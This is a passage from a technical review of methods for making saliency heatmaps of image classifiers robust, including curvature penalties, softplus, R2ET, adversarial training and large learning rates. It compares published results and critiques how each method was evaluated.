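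The bound predicts the effect of $\beta$ roughly correctly but greatly overestimates the effect of the weights. In the group's experiments, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 1 reduced the average Hessian norm from 504 to 59, close to the tenfold reduction expected from the factor $\beta/4$. Weight decay of 0.0005 reduced the average weight norm from 30 to 11. If all six layers had the average norm, the largest term in the bound would shrink by a factor of more than 100,000, but the measured Hessian norm fell only from 504 to 92.

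### Penalising the Hessian directly

The remaining technique adds the squared Hessian norm to the loss, summed over the training images $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} \|H(x)\|_F^2$$

where $\zeta$ is the strength of the penalty. The network has to use softplus, because the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists and training would have nothing to reduce.

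Computing the whole Hessian takes one backward pass through the network for every input value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this would be far too slow to repeat throughout training. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the norm from a random vector instead:

1. Draw a vector $v$ with one independent Gaussian value per pixel, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with one backward pass, and take its dot product with $v$. The result is a single number.
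3. Differentiate that number with respect to the pixels, which takes one more backward pass. This gives the product $Hv$ without ever forming $H$.
4. Use the squared length of $Hv$ as the estimate of $\|H\|_F^2$.

The estimate is right on average because the entries of $v$ are independent. The average of $v_j v_k$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise, so the cross terms drop out:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2 = \sum_{i,j,k} H_{ij} H_{ik}\, \mathbb{E}[v_j v_k] = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^2 = \|H\|_F^2$$

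For example, let $H$ have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so that its squared norm is 9 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 15. Let each entry of $v$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives the same average squared length of $Hv$ as the Gaussian. The vector (1, 1) gives $Hv$ = (4, 3), with squared length 25. The vector (1, −1) gives (2, −1), with squared length 5. Reversing both signs of $v$ doesn't change the squared length, so the average is 15, the squared norm of $H$.

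A single draw gives a poor estimate in this example, but on the CIFAR-10 networks Dombrowski's group found that one random vector estimated the norm with a relative error of only about 6%. Averaging over a batch of images reduced the error further. Such a small error suggests that these networks curve in many directions. If only one direction were curved, the estimate would depend entirely on how closely $v$ lined up with it, and would be off by 50% or more about half the time.

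### Results on CIFAR-10

Dombrowski and colleagues trained well over a hundred versions of one small network, with four convolutional and two dense layers, using different strengths of the three techniques. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the gradient maps before and after adding Gaussian noise, again with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Correlation |
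| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | ReLU | none | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | none | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | none | 86.10% | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | ReLU | none | 81.41% | 0.64 |
| none | softplus, β = 10 | none | 85.61% | 0.34 |
| none | softplus, β = 1 | none | 85.60% | 0.61 |
| none | softplus, β = 10 | $10^{-6}$ | 85.74% | 0.73 |
| none | softplus, β = 10 | $10^{-4}$ | 84.12% | 0.90 |
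| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | $10^{-6}$ | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | $10^{-4}$ | 86.54% | 0.88 |

In the group's headline result, combining all three techniques raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73. Nearly all of this rise comes from the Hessian penalty. Softplus with $\beta = 10$ alone gives 0.34, and adding the penalty of $10^{-6}$ brings the correlation to 0.73 without weight decay. Adding weight decay leaves it at 0.73 but raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The combination is still worthwhile because, with the stronger penalty, it gives a correlation of 0.88 and higher accuracy than the ordinary network.

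The ordinary network is a rather weak baseline, because most networks used in practice are already trained with some weight decay. Compared with the network with only weight decay of 0.0005, the full combination raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.73 and lowers accuracy by 0.4 points.

Networks with a low Hessian norm did not always have stable heatmaps. One softplus network with weight decay of 0.005 had an average Hessian norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. Another, with a Hessian penalty of $10^{-5}$ and no weight decay, had a similar norm of 8.5 but a correlation of 0.84. Weight decay probably shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, and correlation is sensitive only to changes that are large relative to the gradient. The normalised curvature of Srinivas and colleagues, which divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm, might have predicted these results better.

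Laplace noise gave much the same results as Gaussian noise, but softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels completely black or white. One would expect this from a penalty that measures curvature only at the training images, because turning a pixel black or white can move the image well away from the point where training flattened the network.

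### Can a network undo the effect of softplus?

One can object that $\beta$ has no meaning on its own, because a network can absorb it into its weights. Dombrowski's group raise this objection themselves. Two softplus functions with different values of $\beta$ are related by

$$\text{softplus}_{\beta_1}(z) = \frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\, \text{softplus}_{\beta_2}\!\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\, z\right)$$

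Changing a network's $\beta$ from 1 to 10 leaves its output for every image exactly the same if the first layer's weights and every bias except the last layer's are divided by 10, and the last layer's weights are multiplied by 10. The network therefore keeps the same heatmaps and the same stability. By the reverse change, a network with a low $\beta$ can be just as sharply curved as one with a high $\beta$.

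The group answers that training doesn't find such networks. When they trained networks from scratch with different values of $\beta$, the weight norms stayed about the same, averaging 30.0 for $\beta = 10$ and 27.8 for $\beta = 1$ without weight decay. The networks they rescaled by hand had higher average norms and much more variation between layers. The fifth layer had the largest weights in all the trained networks they examined, but not in the rescaled ones.

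This is a reasonable answer for the networks tested, but it is based on one architecture and one training procedure. Weight decay would support it somewhat, because it penalises a network more for compensating for $\beta$ with very large weights in one layer. Anyone checking a finished network should still measure its curvature rather than rely on the value of $\beta$, particularly if the network's owner might have a reason to mislead them.

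The curvature bound passes this test. When the last layer has no activation function, the factor of 10 in $\beta$ and the changes in the weight norms cancel exactly, so the bound is the same for both networks.

### Random noise is not an attack

The main weakness of these experiments is that nobody attacked the networks. Dombrowski and colleagues only added random noise to the images, although they call the altered images adversarially perturbed.

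Noise is also an unusually favourable test for the Hessian penalty. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$. If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\sigma v$ for a random vector $v$ like the one in the estimate, so the average squared change in the gradient map is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|^2 \approx \sigma^2\, \|H\|_F^2$$

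Apart from the constant $\sigma^2$, this is the penalty itself. Training therefore reduced almost exactly the quantity that the test went on to measure.

If values run from 0 to 1, noise of 2.5% on 3,072 values has a total length of about $0.025 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or 1.39, but its component in any particular direction is only about 0.025. An attacker could put the whole 1.39 into the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. If the Hessian stayed constant over that distance and the network curved in only one direction, the attack would change the gradient 55 times as much as the noise does. If the network curved equally in all directions, the attacker would gain nothing. Real networks lie somewhere in between, and the noise test does not measure where.

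### Penalising the worst direction

Wang and colleagues therefore propose Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, corresponding to the direction of strongest curvature. They justify it with the spectral-norm version of the curvature bound, for changes small enough that the Hessian stays roughly constant.

SSR works on ReLU networks because it uses the Hessian of the training loss, not of the class score. The loss turns the network's raw class scores into probabilities, and this step is curved even where the network itself is flat. The approximation, which Wang's group take from Singla and colleagues, is

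$$\tilde{H} = W\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top$$

where $p$ holds the class probabilities and $W$ the derivatives of the raw scores with respect to the pixels. With ten classes, this matrix has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so finding the largest is cheap.

In a ReLU network, the gradient of a raw score changes only at kinks, which the formula leaves out. The formula also depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the eigenvalue is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when both classes have probability 0.5 and about 0.01 when one has probability 0.99. A network could therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. It could also make its gradients smaller, which may reduce the jumps at the kinks as well. The curvature bound therefore doesn't really explain why SSR should stabilise the heatmaps of a ReLU network.

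In tests with real attacks, however, SSR did make heatmaps more stable. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and attacked the heatmaps of 500 images. One attack tried to push the 20 most important pixels out of the top 20, and the other was the targeted attack of Dombrowski's group. For the gradient map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, SSR beat ordinary training on nearly every measure and did about as well as adversarial training.

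### Testing the penalties side by side

Stability can also mean that the most important features stay the most important, even if their scores change. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, argue for this definition because most people can take in only the top few features of a heatmap. The distance between two heatmaps can be a poor measure of this kind of stability. In one image example from *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, by the same group, the heatmap closer to the original shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while a more distant one shared 92%.

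Their method, R2ET, aims to keep the top $k$ features in place. A change $\delta$ to the input alters the gap between the scores of two features, $h_i - h_j$, by roughly $(H_i - H_j)\cdot\delta$, where $H_i$ and $H_j$ are their rows of the Hessian. The group define the thickness of a ranking as the average gap along the straight line from the original input to an altered one. For changes of length up to $\epsilon$, it satisfies approximately

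$$\text{thickness} \ge h_i - h_j - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i - H_j\|$$

The factor of one half appears because the average point on the line is only halfway to the altered input.

The bound shows why lowering the curvature may not be enough. If the gap is 0.3 and the two rows differ by 2, an attacker needs a change of length 0.15 to swap the features. Suppose a penalty halves the difference between the rows but also shrinks the gap to 0.1. A change of 0.10 is then sufficient, so the ranking has become easier to manipulate even though the curvature is lower. R2ET therefore rewards large gaps as well as penalising the Hessian:

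$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} (h_i - h_j) + \lambda_2\, \|H\|$$

Here the features are numbered from most to least important, and the sum runs over every pair with one feature in the top $k$ and one outside it.

The paper compares R2ET with weight decay, softplus, Hessian penalties and SSR under the same attacks, which makes it the most useful test of these defences. Three of its seven datasets, Adult, Bank and COMPAS, are tables about people, with 16 to 28 features each. For MNIST, the network judges whether two handwritten digits are the same, and for ADHD and BP it compares two brain networks. For CIFAR-10, the paper uses ResNet-18.

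The main attack is designed to move features out of the top $k$ without changing the prediction. The table shows the percentage of the top $k$ features that remained there after the attack, with $k = 8$ for the three tabular datasets about people and $k = 50$ for the others. For each defence, the group chose the most stable version whose predictions were about as good as the ordinary network's.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
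| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 69.4 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Hessian penalty, estimated | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Hessian penalty, exact | 89.6 | 81.9 | 77.2 | – | – | – | – |
| SSR | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – | – |
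| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| R2ET without Hessian penalty | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |

Weight decay did almost nothing for the images, although it clearly helped against random noise. Softplus worked very well on the tables of data about people but not on images or brain networks. The estimated Hessian penalty showed the opposite pattern, raising the overlap from 59.0% to 85.2% on MNIST and from 66.5% to 77.1% on CIFAR-10 but making the rankings slightly less stable on all three tables.

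The group conclude that methods which only reduce curvature perform unstably and usually badly. That is fair for the tabular data about people, but too harsh for the images. The estimated Hessian penalty came within half a point of R2ET on MNIST and beat the main version of R2ET on CIFAR-10. An R2ET variant that compares only the features closest to the cut-off reached 78.0% on CIFAR-10, less than a point above the penalty. The penalty also had the best score on BP, although its predictions were somewhat worse than the variant's.

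The poor results on tabular data depend on how the group trained the networks. When they retrained a finished ordinary network with the estimated penalty for up to ten epochs (passes through the data), the overlap rose above the ordinary network's on all three datasets, for instance to 92.1% on Adult.

The CIFAR-10 results also come from retraining finished networks, and the retrained networks all used softplus. Ten epochs of retraining may be too few for weight decay to shrink the weights much, so 64.2% is weak evidence against it. On MNIST the group trained every network from scratch, and weight decay didn't help there either.

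The estimated penalty in this comparison is also not the random-vector penalty of Dombrowski's group, although the paper attributes it to them. It measures how much the gradient changes over one tiny step $\kappa v$:

$$\left\| \frac{\nabla f(x + \kappa v) - \nabla f(x)}{\kappa} \right\|$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. The direction $v$ is not random. It takes only the sign of each component of the gradient, scaled to length one, so it always points somewhat uphill. An attacker who wants to keep the score constant has to move at right angles to the gradient, and the penalty may not measure the curvature in those directions very well. It is encouraging that it still worked on images, but the random-vector version might do better or worse.

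SSR and the exact Hessian penalty were too slow for the larger datasets in this study, so these results are not evidence for or against SSR's success on CIFAR-10. On Bank and COMPAS, SSR did worse than ordinary training.

### How hard the attacks were

The results depend heavily on the choice of attack. The group also ran an attack that maximises the squared distance between the heatmaps. On ADHD, it left 81.1% of the ordinary network's top features in place, compared with 45.5% for the attack on the ranking. On COMPAS, the figures were 99.7% and 84.2%, so anyone using only the distance attack would have thought the ordinary network needed no defence. The difference was smaller on images, at 64.0% against 59.0% on MNIST.

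Both attacks seem to have been quite small on CIFAR-10. They took 100 steps of length 0.05, so at most 5 in total. The group's settings for SmoothGrad suggest that pixel values ran from 0 to 255. If so, a change of length 5 spread evenly over an image would alter each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. The attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests could change every value by between 2 and 16 levels. The ordinary network lost a third of its top pixels even to the small CIFAR-10 attack, but the results don't show how well the defended networks would resist a larger one.

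The overlaps on the tabular datasets about people also look better than they are, because these datasets have so few features. Two unrelated rankings of the 16 features in COMPAS would share half of their top 8 on average.

The group repeated the ranking attack on integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. On MNIST, integrated gradients kept 82.8% of its top pixels on the ordinary network, nearly as many as the gradient map kept on the network trained with the estimated Hessian penalty. Integrated gradients kept 89.5% when combined with that penalty. Choosing a more stable explanation method can therefore provide much of the stability that retraining does, at least on this dataset. But on ADHD, SmoothGrad was less stable than the plain gradient map on the ordinary network, at 39.0% against 45.5%.

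### Penalising changes in the heatmap itself

Training can also penalise changes in the heatmap without mentioning curvature at all. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name robust attribution regularisation, and IG-NORM, the version based on integrated gradients, is theirs. In general terms, a penalty of this kind has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(h(x + \delta),\, h(x)\big)$$

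where $D$ measures the difference between two heatmaps. At each training step, the procedure searches for the small change $\delta$ that alters the heatmap most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce its effect.

This resembles an actual attack more closely than a Hessian penalty does, because the search covers a whole neighbourhood and can find a sharp bend some distance from the training image, whereas the Hessian describes the network at one point. A heatmap penalty that compares only the patterns also ignores harmless curvature. It would not penalise the function $50x_1^2$, whose heatmap pattern no attack can change, but a Hessian penalty would.

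However, the search adds a lot of computation to training. A gradient-based heatmap already contains derivatives, so finding the worst $\delta$ requires second derivatives, and the search has to start again for every batch of images. Wang and colleagues designed SSR partly to avoid this computation. In their CIFAR-10 tests, IG-NORM gave more stable heatmaps than SSR or adversarial training, but it took much longer to train and lost accuracy. It also converged slowly and was sensitive to the initial weights, so they reported the best of several attempts, which may make it look slightly better than it is.

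A heatmap penalty also commits the defender to one explanation method and one measure of difference. A network's integrated gradients could in principle be stable while its gradient map remained easy to manipulate. This does not seem to be a serious problem for IG-NORM, which performed best overall when Wang and colleagues attacked the gradient map and SmoothGrad as well as integrated gradients. The measure of difference may matter more, since a penalty on the overall distance treats all pixels alike and may do little to preserve which pixels rank highest.

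## Adversarially trained networks compared with the simpler defences

Like training with a heatmap penalty, adversarial training starts each step by searching for the most harmful small change to the image. Here, though, the most harmful change is the one that most raises the network's loss, rather than the one that most alters the heatmap. Engineers use adversarial training to protect predictions against ordinary adversarial examples, so a more stable heatmap is a by-product.

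The usual way to write it is as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ for the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit $\epsilon$ is the training budget. Training alternates between two steps:

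1. Search for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step that raises the loss, cuts back any pixel that has moved by more than $\epsilon$, and repeats.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used 40 search steps for each batch of CIFAR-10 images, which makes training many times slower. A faster version uses one step.

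### Why protecting the prediction may steady the heatmap

A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\delta$. The most harmful change therefore moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\delta = \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

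When the allowed perturbations are small, adversarial training works roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The penalty shrinks the gradient, which limits how much it can change.

The penalty also favours sparse gradients, which concentrate on a few pixels. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the first. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, the most harmful change points along the gradient, and the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length, which is the same for both.

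Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They study a close variant of adversarial training, combined with weight decay, and let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero. In the limit, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one with the lowest combined total of the average sum of absolute gradient values and the size of the weights needed to represent it. They expect a similar result for standard adversarial training but have not proved it.

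Their experiments used much deeper networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Adversarial training made the gradients much smaller and apparently sparser, even with budgets small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged. One of their sparsity measures counts the gradient components below a fixed threshold, so it would rise whenever the gradient shrinks, even if the gradient became no sparser. Hoyer sparsity, which also rose with the budget, is more convincing because it depends only on the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the Euclidean length. It did not rise when they limited the Euclidean length of the change to the input, as expected from the argument above.

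Adversarial training may also reduce curvature directly. The loss at the altered image includes a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, so a search over a whole neighbourhood finds places where the loss curves upwards, and training then flattens them. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) gives some evidence for smoother gradients. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at the nearest point found where the predicted class changes. On ImageNet, the distance between the two was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. Two gradients scaled to length one are at most 2 apart, so these distances must come from unscaled gradients, and part of the drop may only reflect that adversarially trained networks have smaller gradients.

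### A small gradient can still turn

Protecting the prediction does not guarantee that the heatmap's pattern is stable. Take the two-pixel network

$$g(x) = 0.1\,\max(x_1, x_2)$$

Changing each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most $0.1\epsilon$, so the prediction is hard to attack. The gradient is (0.1, 0) where pixel 1 is brighter and (0, 0.1) where pixel 2 is brighter, so it is small and as sparse as possible everywhere. But when the input changes from (0.500, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.500), the heatmap moves all the importance from pixel 1 to pixel 2, although the score is 0.05 for both inputs.

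Whether real adversarially trained networks behave like this is a question for experiments.

### The comparison on Imagenette

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared adversarial training with several simpler defences under the same attack. Their main dataset was Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information from them using attention weights. The defences were:

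- **Softplus from the start:** train and predict with a smooth activation function. For the transformer, this was GELU, another smooth function.
- **Softplus after training:** swap the activation function of a finished ReLU network.
- **Gradient penalty:** add the squared length of the input gradient to the loss.
- **Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM):** train the network to keep a low loss when its weights, rather than its pixels, change slightly.
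- **Large learning rate:** change nothing except the size of the training steps.

The table gives accuracy and the worst-case sensitivity of the gradient map, averaged over 500 images, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 2 (complete reversal).

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
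| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Softplus or GELU from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Softplus or GELU after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to turning the gradient by about 36 degrees, 0.21 to about 12 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. On ResNet-50, adversarial training reduced the sensitivity by about two thirds, while the gradient penalty, softplus training and the large learning rate each reduced it by more than four fifths. On ViT-B/16 the differences were much smaller, partly because its gradient map was already fairly stable.

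The large learning rate added no computation to training. Adversarial training and SAM needed a second forward and backward pass at each step, and the gradient penalty made training about four times slower.

Softplus after training gave a perfectly stable heatmap on ResNet-50 only because it reduced the network's accuracy to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. In β-smoothing, the original network would still make the predictions, but the heatmap would come from the softplus network. Mehrpanah's group give this as a reason not to judge a defence by stability alone. They also warn against relying on several correlated measures, and cite Kamath and colleagues' *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) as an example.

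### Weak adversarial training and a slow baseline

The adversarial training in this comparison was very weak. The training budget for ResNet-50 was 0.0001, which is less than 3% of one brightness level on any of the usual pixel scales. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used a budget of one brightness level on the same dataset, and Wang, Fredrikson and Datta tested ImageNet networks trained with budgets of four and eight levels. Mehrpanah and colleagues searched over settings and gave priority to accuracy, which would tend to favour a small budget. Even this weak training reduced the sensitivity by two thirds, and stronger training might have reduced it further.

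The undefended network may also be an unusually weak baseline. The group trained it with a learning rate of 0.005, a hundredth of the 0.5 used for the large-rate version, because some of the other defences fail to train at high rates. Someone who already trains with a fairly large rate would start with more stable heatmaps and gain less from adding a defence. Adversarial training, softplus and the gradient penalty were also tested only at the low rate, so the results don't show how they would perform at a higher one.

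The scores varied a lot between images. The spread was 0.5 for the network without a defence, 0.3 for adversarial training and 0.2 for the large learning rate. As scores can hardly fall below zero, an average of 0.10 with a spread of 0.2 means that most heatmaps barely changed while a minority changed much more. The attack also ran for only ten steps, whereas most of the attacks by Dombrowski's group on undefended heatmaps ran for 1,500. A longer attack might change the ranking as well as the scores.

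The ranking of the defences depends on the explanation method. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, adversarial training and softplus training had the lowest sensitivity, 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the large learning rate and 0.08 for the gradient penalty. For Grad-CAM, adversarial training had the highest sensitivity, 0.15, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for the other three.

### Smaller datasets

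Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger images but little training data. They used smaller convolutional networks and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The figures are again for the gradient map, and lower is better.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, STL-10 | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | ViT-Tiny, STL-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
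| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Softplus or GELU from the start | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Large learning rate | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| SAM | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.91 |

On ResNet-18, adversarial training beat the large learning rate, and the gradient penalty made the heatmap less stable than it was with no defence. Adversarial training was also the best defence for ViT-Tiny on STL-10. The group suggest that adversarial training is particularly effective on CIFAR-10 compared with larger datasets, but the difference could equally be because the ResNet-18 had ten times the training budget of the ResNet-50.

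Using softplus from the start of training gave the lowest or joint-lowest sensitivity on all three convolutional networks, excluding the swap after training. This is better than softplus's mixed record in the R2ET comparison might suggest. Only adversarial training and the large learning rate reduced sensitivity in all six combinations of network and dataset, though the large rate reduced it only slightly for ViT-Tiny on STL-10.

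### Adversarial training at normal strength

In Wang and Kong's attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, full-strength adversarial training (TRADES) stabilised the gradient map about as well as IG-NORM, and in the SSR experiments of 2020 it did about as well as SSR. IG-NORM and SSR were both designed for heatmaps. These findings suggest that the Imagenette results, which came from a weak version of adversarial training, understate what the method can do.

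But full-strength adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, that accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette and from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 1.6% to 12.2% on Imagenette.

That study tested stability by adding Gaussian noise to the images without changing the prediction, then measuring the structural similarity between the heatmaps before and after. Adversarial training increased the similarity on Imagenette, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. This test provides weaker evidence than Wang and Kong's attacks.

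Adversarial training made the heatmaps worse on another measure, relative output stability, which divides the change in the heatmap by the change in the network's raw class scores. Lower values are better. For the gradient map, the value rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on Imagenette. The paper presents this as a trade-off between sparse heatmaps and stable ones. A less worrying explanation is that adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which raises the value for the same change in the heatmap. The value can therefore rise even if the heatmap has become more stable under a given change to the image.

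The paper's remedy adds a smoothing block after the first group of convolutional layers. The block blurs each channel of the feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature map. Unlike SmoothGrad, the block is part of the network, so it affects the predictions as well as the heatmap.

With the block, relative output stability improved to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.77 on Imagenette, but hardly changed on CIFAR-10, at 2.54. Structural similarity under noise improved further, most clearly on Imagenette, but accuracy there fell another four points to 66.6%. In a survey of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, 58% found the smoothed network's heatmaps easiest to understand, compared with 27% for adversarial training alone and 15% for ordinary training. The study did not include attacks on the heatmaps.

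### Why the learning rate matters

It may seem odd that larger training steps could stabilise a heatmap. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain it in two stages, the first of which concerns the weights. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$ for a single weight $w$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w - \eta a w = (1 - \eta a)\,w$$

A gradient descent step brings the network closer to the minimum of a valley in the loss only if the valley's curvature $a$ is less than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.005, training can settle in a valley with a curvature of up to 400. At 0.5 the limit is 4, and the steps overshoot in any sharper valley. A large learning rate therefore tends to leave the network in a flat region of the loss. Researchers call the point just before training becomes unstable the edge of stability.

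The second stage goes from weights to pixels. The first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $d$ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the product $Wx$. Then the gradient with respect to the weights has length $\|d\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is $W^\top d$, which is no longer than $\|W\|\,\|d\|$. Putting these together gives

$$\|\nabla_x\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W\|$$

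If a network's output responds weakly to changes in its first-layer weights, it must also respond fairly weakly to changes in the pixels, unless those weights are very large. The theorem extends this to all the layers.

The argument is more convincing for a limit on the gradient's size than for a limit on its direction. To extend it from size to direction, the group approximate the Hessian of the loss by the part that depends only on first derivatives. As with SSR, this approximation ignores the kinks of a ReLU network, so the theory only partly explains the measured stability.

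The theory also assumes a constant learning rate and a network close to the end of its training, whereas the researchers gradually lowered the rate in their experiments. They checked another assumption, about the factor that links weights to pixels, only on a small MNIST network. They did find on MNIST that the benefit appears early in training. They caution that the theory may not hold for adaptive optimisers, which are common and adjust the step size for each weight.

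A large learning rate also has practical drawbacks. Training diverges if the rate is too high, and on ResNet-50 the heatmaps became less stable again at the highest usable rates. Vision transformers became unstable when every layer used a large rate, so the group made the rate for the final classifying layer ten times smaller than for the other layers.

### Heatmaps made from attention weights

Attention weights are another way to draw a heatmap for a transformer. They determine how much each patch contributes when the network combines information across patches. The weights are usually computed with a softmax function, so they are positive and sum to one.

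Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of these maps depends on their entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. With two patches, if a network can only produce the weights (0.5, 0.5), its map cannot change. If it can also produce weights as uneven as (0.9, 0.1), an attacker might be able to reverse them to (0.1, 0.9). A lower minimum entropy therefore leaves more room for manipulation. Their theorem assumes that an attacker can reach any set of weights with at least the minimum entropy, so it gives an upper limit on how much an attack could change the map, and a real attack may change it less.

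A large learning rate tends to make attention more uneven, which can make attention maps less stable while the gradient map becomes more stable. On Imagenette with softmax attention, the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35 with the large rate and to 0.30 with the gradient penalty. Adversarial training lowered it slightly, to 0.10. But the rollout map's average entropy was then 5.27, the highest possible value, and it was already 5.26 without a defence. At this level of entropy, all patches have nearly the same weight, so the map is stable but gives the viewer very little information.

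The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, where the large rate lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's attention map from 0.91 to 0.00, while that of attention rollout rose from 0.70 to 0.77. The group claims only that gains often fail to carry over.

They also replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights need not sum to one. On Imagenette, the large rate then reduced the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.47 to 0.33, and that of attention rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. This supports their diagnosis, but the last layer's map had a sensitivity of only 0.14 with softmax attention and no defence. The new attention had made that map less stable, and the large rate recovered only part of the loss. The large rate helped with only one of the activation functions they tried, and the weights of existing transformers cannot be used with the new attention.

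### Training on examples chosen for the heatmap

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, propose a scheme called ATEX (adversarial training on explanations), which aims at heatmaps but only constrains predictions. It starts with a finished network $f$ and trains a new network $g$ to imitate it:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map of $f$ for a training image, and treat it as a direction in the space of images.
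2. Move the image a short distance along that direction, and record the output of $f$ there.
3. From the new position, move a short distance in a random direction at right angles to the map.
4. Train $g$ to give the output recorded in step 2 at this final position, as well as to match $f$ on the original image.

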